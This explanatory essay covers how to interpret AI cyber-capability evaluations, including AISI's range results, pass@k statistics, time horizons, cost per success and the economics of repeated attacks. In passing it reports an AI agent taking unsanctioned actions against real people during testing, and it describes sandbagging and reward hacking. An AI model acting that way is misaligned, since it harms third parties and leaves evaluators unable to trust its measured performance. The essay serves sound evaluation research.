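# From a single successful demonstration to a threat at scale: reading AI dangerous-capability evaluations

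## What does a single success in a dangerous-capability test show?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In AI safety, the term mostly refers to tests on tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone develop a biological weapon. Governments, AI developers and specialist companies run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs before the public can use it. The results also reach ministers, company boards and newspapers, where a long technical exercise is often reduced to the claim that an AI has done something dangerous for the first time.

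In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a result of this sort in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network where testers can safely try out a multi-stage attack. This range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of its 10 runs. A run is one attempt at a test task, from start to success or cut-off, and the success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, here 30%. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes.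 Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone has gained access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no active defenders and differed from real networks in other ways. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the range.

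### Who runs the tests, and why

In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, AISI describes its role as identifying potential risks from frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, before they reach the public. It mostly tests general-purpose models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the hacking skill it measures is found in the same systems that people use for office work. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two examined a Chinese model together for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

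AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what malicious users could do with them. A score from such a test therefore describes the model without those filters, rather than the product subscribers use. Permissive testing is also risky. In July 2026 AISI found that an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge.

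Developers have a more specific reason to test, because several of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. To apply such a threshold, a developer needs to know whether a model meets it but doesn't need to forecast how many attacks will follow.

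A well-designed test is based on a threat model, an explicit account of who would cause harm, by what route, with what resources and against whom. The Last Ones fits an attacker who already has a foothold in a small company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to the AI. Results also depend heavily on the scaffold and on elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, and the scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, for instance by improving the scaffold or raising the token budget, and a capable model can look harmless if that effort is weak.

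### Results since April 2026

Other models soon completed The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs, according to the news site The Decoder. AISI's later article *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the figure as 3 of 10, without commenting on the difference. It also reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier failure on Cooling Tower therefore did not show the limit of what the model could do, and the improvement came without a new product launch.

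Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were behind closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far into The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

By then the range had almost stopped being useful for testing the strongest models, and AISI built harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these, Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise, so the models had to find their own. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all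 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI attached many caveats, which Zorz (2026) sets out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team, human or automated, to respond to the intrusion. The models only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. The network was small and had no real users, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence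 agency, did not wait for a test without these gaps before issuing a warning. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that AI can take over a company network may mean that a model can do it at all, can do it regularly, or can do it against many real targets with serious effect. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

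A single success shows that a model can do the task, and 3 successes in 10 runs show this as well as 10 in 10 would. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound on capability, meaning the system can do at least this much. Evaluators still need to check what the model did and under what conditions. The two Astra models, for example, took over Zero Energy from a somewhat easier start than AISI had planned, because the router was misconfigured.

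Measuring how regularly a model succeeds takes repeated runs, and ten runs are few. A model with a true success rate of 30% will quite often succeed in two or four runs out of ten, so the gap between 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview could easily be chance. The runs also all took place on the same network. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy nearly every time under AISI's conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about another company's network. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that a score on a standard set of tasks predicts performance on other tasks from that set, but real-world tasks do not come from any such set.

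A success on a cyber range is only initial evidence that a model could cause serious harm to many real targets. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts already inside and works through a sequence of weaknesses that experts laid out in advance across about 20 machines. The test did not include choosing victims, breaking in, coping with whoever is watching, or turning control of some computers into money or damage, all of which a criminal group has to do.

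The same gap appears in the thresholds. AISI said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" definition. The results bear most directly on the part of the definition about new attack strategies against hardened targets, because the models were given only an objective. They offer little direct evidence on the part about many real-world critical systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network. The evaluation company Irregular used a wider range of targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws across those targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but this need not contradict AISI's finding, because each evaluator builds its own targets and they have no shared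 definition of "hardened".

### What different assessments allow one to infer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three kinds of assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than a model its developer already considers safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is acceptable too. The developer can infer the same if the two models perform alike and the new one will get the same safeguards. Both inferences depend on the earlier judgement, so if that was wrong, the new one is too. A higher score shows only that the earlier judgement does not cover the new model.

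In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model can supply a particular skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack and need to cause severe harm. The Forum's example is practical laboratory skill, which novices lack. If the model cannot supply it, the developer can infer that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had access to the model. That result is reassuring only if the experts picked the right obstacle. If the model does supply the skill, it removes one barrier, but others may remain. The Forum then advises adding precautionary safeguards or running a fuller assessment.

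The fuller assessment is a threat simulation, in which evaluators stage a large part of a threat scenario from end to end. In the biological case, novices might attempt a simulated sequence of the core steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures uplift, or how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. This design does not depend on guessing the bottlenecks correctly, and a developer can use it to quantify the risk and check whether planned safeguards would be adequate. Studies with human participants take longer and need more expertise than automated tests, which is one reason developers often start with benchmarks.

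AISI's ranges come closest to threat simulations because they cover a long stretch of an attack, but they don't compare human attackers working with and without the model. The 3 successes in 10 came from a model acting alone, so they don't measure uplift. AISI did not measure uplift to human attackers on Zero Energy either.

### Reading a success as a threat, and a low score as safety

According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics responded to the alarm over Mythos Preview by pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair answer to anyone who took the April result as a forecast of imminent disaster. It does not weaken AISI's own conclusion, because AISI had not predicted the number of attacks.

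Martin (2026) reports a similar pattern more widely in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*: by late September 2026, software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. Obstacles outside the tests may still have been holding attackers back, or the fixes may have been working. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Range scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the NCSC official whose warning Martin covers expected AI-enabled attacks to grow.

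The opposite mistake is to take a low score as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart cite an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of flaw. When researchers on a project named Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The low score had reflected the testers' set-up as much as the model's ability, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have seen the best a model can do.

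AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It can also be unclear why a model stalls. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A model may also refuse a task it could perform, or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

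Low scores still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but it is doubtful that they can outdo a state with its own specialists. A low score is therefore reassuring only about a particular kind of attacker, and only if the testers tried at least as hard as that attacker would.

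A single success is not enough to predict harm. The prediction also depends on how reliably the model can repeat the success, what each success costs, and how closely the test conditions resemble real ones. Operational bottlenecks, meaning steps outside the tested task that must also succeed before harm follows, may remain. The type of user matters too, because a model that lets novices do what only experts could do before adds to the number of possible attackers, while one that saves experts time lets existing attackers do more.

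## How reliably must an AI succeed before repetition makes it dangerous?

A model that fails nine times in ten can still be dangerous if someone can run it repeatedly. How reliable it has to be depends on whether the attack allows only one try or can fail a hundred times with little consequence for the attacker.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that all k runs fail is then (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. If p is 10%, 16 runs give about an 81% chance of at least one success, and even if p is only 1%, 69 runs give about a 50% chance.

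Evaluators use the same idea to score models. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs, so pass@1 is simply the average success rate. Developers and AISI choose different values of k, as the appendix to Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos Preview makes clear. AISI's scores on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by finding a hidden string, are average pass@1 rates. OpenAI reports pass@12 on its own set of such tasks and pass@16 on its 15 in-house cyber ranges. Anthropic uses pass@8 for a test on smart contracts, the programs that control funds on a blockchain. If runs are independent, the same model would get very different scores on these measures:

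| Success rate per run (pass@1) | pass@8 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |

A 10% score from one evaluator and an 81% score from another could describe the same model, if the first measures success per attempt and the second measures at least one success in 16 attempts (pass@16). A reader who misses this difference might conclude that the second model is eight times as good. A pass@16 result on a single range is even less informative about reliability, because a model that succeeds once in 16 runs gets the same score as one that succeeds every time.

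### Why failures tend to repeat

The table is only right if runs are independent, and often they aren't. If a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 10%, as before, but its pass@16 is also 10%, because extra runs don't solve any more tasks. A model with a 10% chance on every task would have the same average, so evaluators have to look at the results task by task.

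Real results fall between these extremes. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks about half the time, its average success rate was around 50%, and the formula predicts that it would solve 98% of the tasks at least once in six runs. It actually solved about two thirds. METR normally gives each task six runs, and a model with a 5% chance of solving a task would fail all six nearly three quarters of the time. More runs would therefore probably have produced a few more successes, but far fewer than the formula suggests.

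The results on Zero Energy were also all-or-nothing, so there is little reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed, would have succeeded with a few more tries. Sometimes a model fails because the test's token limit is too low. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the six longest tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises. The model solved five of them every time under the usual token limit, and it solved the sixth every time once the limit was removed.

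Attackers who don't care which victim they hit can benefit from repetition even when retrying against the same victim is useless. Suppose that one company network in ten has a weakness that a model always finds, and that the model can do nothing against the other nine. An attacker who uses the model 16 times on one randomly chosen network still has only a 10% chance of getting in, but using it once on each of 16 randomly chosen networks gives an 81% chance of getting into at least one.

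### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion in a small sample. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, which is consistent with a rate from 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap so much that these scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. Two sets of ten runs by the same model would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

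A model that fails ten runs out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, 16 independent runs would almost certainly include a success. According to Epoch AI, in June 2026 every model except the newer Mythos Preview had succeeded in 0 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a record compatible with some of them having a real but modest ability. To show with the same confidence that a success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Perfect scores are uncertain too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which at the same confidence level means its true rate there is above roughly 78%.

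Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how many tries the attacker gets. With 16 independent tries, a true success rate of 11% already gives about an 84% chance of at least one success, so a true rate of 60% would make little practical difference. With a single try, the attacker would probably fail if the rate were 11% but would be more likely than not to succeed if it were 60%.

### Chains of steps

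Most attacks need many things to go right in sequence. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and any failure ended the run, it would finish about 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A small gain at each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which may be one reason scores on long tasks jump between versions.

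A model that can notice and repair its mistakes is more likely to finish. If it gets one independent second try at each failed step, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of finishing rises from 19% to 92%, with no improvement in its first attempts. The models that solved Zero Energy had some of this ability. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. But steps differ in difficulty, and a second try helps little at a step the model cannot do.

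If a mistake can't be repaired, the model has to be right every time. Pass^k measures this as the share of tasks that a model solves in all k runs. If runs are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, pass^k equals p^k, so a model that is right 90% of the time is right four times in a row only about 66% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares best-case and consistent scores on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they got at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The gap between the best-case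 and consistent scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. The questions are also harmless, and the models answered them in one turn without tools, which gave them less opportunity to catch a mistake than an agent has on a long task. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that can do the hard parts of an attack will get the easy parts right every time.

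### When a failed attempt has a price

Someone who looks for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail without the program's maker finding out, and each failed run takes some time and computing. A failed break-in on a monitored network may alert the target, who can then close the gap. A failed laboratory procedure uses up material and possibly weeks of work, and a failed act of sabotage may end in arrest.

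A simple model shows how much this matters. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the whole effort, and suppose that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is then p / (p + (1−p)d). For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, the result changes quickly with d:

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
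| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

To give an attacker even odds, the model needs a success rate of 50% if every failure is final, but only about 1% if one failure in a hundred is. The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on the setting, and a rate of 10% could be alarming in one and tolerable in another. The formula again treats attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances.

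Current range scores give an estimate of p but almost no information about d, because the ranges have had no active defenders. AISI plans to add active defences to its future tests.

Even if each attacker gets only one try, several attackers can each make an attempt. If 16 groups each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time. This figure also assumes that their failures are independent, but groups that rely on the same model may all fail at the same point.

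### Telling a success from a failure

A pass@k score depends on a grader who can recognise the right answer. Attackers usually have no such grader, and repetition may gain them nothing unless they can tell which attempts worked. Suppose a model answers a technical question correctly 10% of the time, and someone collects 16 answers but cannot tell good ones from bad. If they pick one at random, their chance of being right is still 10%. An expert might quickly discard most of the wrong answers. Pass@16 is therefore a better guide to what an expert could get from a model than to what a novice could.

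Hacking is unusual in how often an attacker can check whether an attempt worked. The attacker can run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and see whether it gives access. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms when it searched for flaws partly because it was good at writing exploits, and a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. This doesn't prevent every false alarm. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and reported four false ones.

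Professional testers have to check apparent successes too. METR looks for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. An attacker working at scale would need a similar check, especially for work whose results take weeks to appear.

### Time horizons

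Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR's time horizon expresses a model's reliability as a task length. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

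An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability level chosen. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). If one extends the curve that those two points determine, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, but would still succeed 10% of the time on tasks of about 34 hours. The 99% figure matters for an attacker who has one chance, and the 10% figure for one who can retry without penalty.

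The data support these extensions only as illustrations, not as measurements. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in mid-2026. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. This similarity in difficulty also makes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes a rough figure, because in that range a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

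AISI estimates 80% horizons for hacking tasks under its usual token limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

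By then the test was nearly too easy to measure the models' limits. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. METR ran into a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

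METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its newest results, from November 2026, and adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, the tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes 80% of the time are probably a good deal shorter. Faisal adds that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement, whereas most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check.

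The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as one work week could then be about two working days, or more than two weeks.

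## What does each success cost, and who can pay?

An attacker who can retry as often as they like still has to pay for every attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded, or equivalently the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If each run costs $1, a model that solves a task in only 1% of runs can still produce a success for $100 on average.

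### Two worked results

Irregular gives figures for a state-of-the-art model on two of its hacking challenges. In one, the model had to exploit an incorrectly used cryptographic scheme. In the other, it had to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. The last column of the table follows from the other figures if runs are independent.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success | Spending after which 1 buyer in 20 still has no success |
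|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | about $670 |
| Moving through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | about $2,850 |

The model failed more than 95% of the time on both challenges. Irregular still argues that evaluators should treat the challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford what each success costs.

An expected cost is an average, so some buyers would spend more before their first success. At a success rate of 1.7%, half of buyers would have a success within 41 runs, for about $156. More than a third would still have no success after spending the expected $224, and one in 20 would have none after 175 runs, or roughly $670. For any low success rate, a buyer who wants to be 95% sure of a success needs about three times the expected cost.

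The estimate also depends on how accurate the measured success rate is. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but 4.16% would fit one success in 24 runs. If so, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost anywhere from about $200 to $5,400.

The expected cost of a success also depends on when testers stop a run. Irregular stopped runs after 100 steps on the cryptography challenge and after 1,000 on the network challenge, which partly explains the difference in cost. Successful runs on the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, so nearly all of the $965 went on failed runs that continued for much longer. If every success had come before a run reached $15, a $15 limit would have lowered the expected cost to about $350. Irregular suggests basing the limit on what the relevant attackers could spend instead of on an arbitrary number of steps.

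If a model never succeeds, the formula gives no answer, and Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. Again assuming independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that the expected cost per success is at least about a third of what they spent, which is over $3,000 in the first case and less than $1 in the second.

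### Which attackers the measure fits

Irregular designed the measure for attackers with limited money who target many systems, can try again, face few consequences when they fail and need only occasional success. These attackers also benefit because defenders often have to pick out real threats from a mass of failed attempts and harmless traffic. Irregular considers operations that cost $100 or even $1,000 affordable for them. A price cut alone can therefore increase the threat. If a new model is no more skilled than the old one but a hundred times cheaper, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000.

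The measure does not fit a skilled group, often one working for a state, that wants to get into one particular live system. Such a group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts, because a failed attempt may end the operation or cause a political incident. It can easily afford $965, but it cannot risk the 23 failures that come, on average, with each success at a 4.16% success rate.

Irregular notes that attackers who have invested in good tools may pay less per success than the evaluators did, while amateurs who cannot reproduce the evaluators' scaffold may pay more. It adds that active defences, which most tests leave out, can make successes more expensive as well as rarer. Prices also change quickly, so Irregular recommends repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts beside dollar figures. It also notes that system cards, the documents in which developers report the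 tests run on a model, usually contain little or no cost analysis.

### What a larger token budget buys

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied how scores depend on inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. They varied the amount a model could use, measured in tokens, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

The study's main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model had five runs at each task under each of two feedback conditions, always with the same simple scaffold. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if the model kept giving the same answer. The gains below are the differences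 between results at the study's token limits and results at the highest limits that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
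| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising because their limits were already high and the study less than doubled them. Raising the HealthBench limit more than 600-fold had almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

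McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the token limit, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The bar was low, since a model counted as still improving if it gained one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. Extra tokens therefore help most when a model can already make some progress.

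Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, they also needed fewer tokens per solution, which lowers the cost per success unless the price per token rises enough to offset this.

A fixed budget allows one long run or several shorter ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten runs, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the gain was only about three points, and splitting a small budget did not help there because each run ended before the model made much progress. The newest models benefited least from splitting. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for the cyber tasks, but those also require long sequences of actions, so many short attempts may work less well than one long one.

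### Knowing whether an answer was right

In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Being able to resubmit raised eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without, and on SWE-Bench Pro by 16 with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

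Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

The cyber results all come from runs with feedback, which is fairly realistic for hacking but would be much less realistic for laboratory advice. McFadyen and colleagues think feedback is most appropriate where an outside check already exists, such as running a piece of code, and less appropriate for open-ended expert questions.

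### Low and high budgets

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need results at both low and high budgets. A low-budget score shows what someone with few resources could get from a model, while a high-budget score is a better guide to what a well-funded group could do. A score at only one budget can overstate or understate the threat, depending on which attacker the reader has in mind.

Even the study's highest budget is modest in dollars, though. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI. At the same rate, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows on its shorter cyber tasks would cost about $2. Many individuals could afford the $85 run, but they would also need a suitable scaffold and the knowledge to use it. A state could pay for thousands of runs, so results that are still rising at the token limit are weak evidence of the most a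 state could achieve. The study also understates what is achievable because it uses a single, simple scaffold, and it describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

### The economics of many targets

Irregular's cheap, repeated attack resembles the business model of mass-market cybercrime, which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research analysed in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Herley wanted to explain why so few internet users become victims even though many neglect basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Phishing is scalable because, once the attacker has the infrastructure, sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). A targeted attacker reaches far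 fewer people and can make up for it only by choosing victims worth much more than average. Most people aren't worth the effort, so they never experience most attacks.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, turned the argument into a simple model. Each attack costs the attacker C. A viable target, meaning one who ends up paying, brings a net gain of G, and everyone else brings nothing. If d is the share of viable targets in the population, attacking everyone is profitable only when

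d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from each viable target is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. If an attack costs nothing, which is nearly true of spam, a single viable target is enough to make attacking everyone profitable.

Attackers can do better by picking out likely victims, but they make mistakes, and false leads cost money. Herley gives an example in which the gain is nine times the cost and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about a quarter of the population, and 8.2% of the population become victims. If only 1% are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 1.6% of the population, and 0.34% become victims. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims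 24-fold.

This explains the odd wording of the emails in the paper's title. Sending these emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation that takes up the scammer's time. A story most people find ridiculous puts off those who would eventually back out, so the scammer spends that time on the few who might pay.

Herley also shows why a small budget is a handicap even when attacks are profitable on average. Suppose each attack costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. The attacker also can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan, because either could produce 500 failures in a row.

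### What automation changes

An AI system that can hold the conversation makes false leads cheaper. In Herley's model, this raises both the attacker's profit and the number of people worth attacking. In his example with 1% viable targets, if the cost of an attack falls to a tenth and everything else stays the same, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 17.5% of the population instead of 1.6%. The share who become victims rises from 0.34% to 0.80%. The number of people attacked therefore grows about elevenfold, while the number of victims slightly more than doubles. Most of the additional attacks would fail, so a rise in attempted attacks would be a poor measure of the rise in harm.

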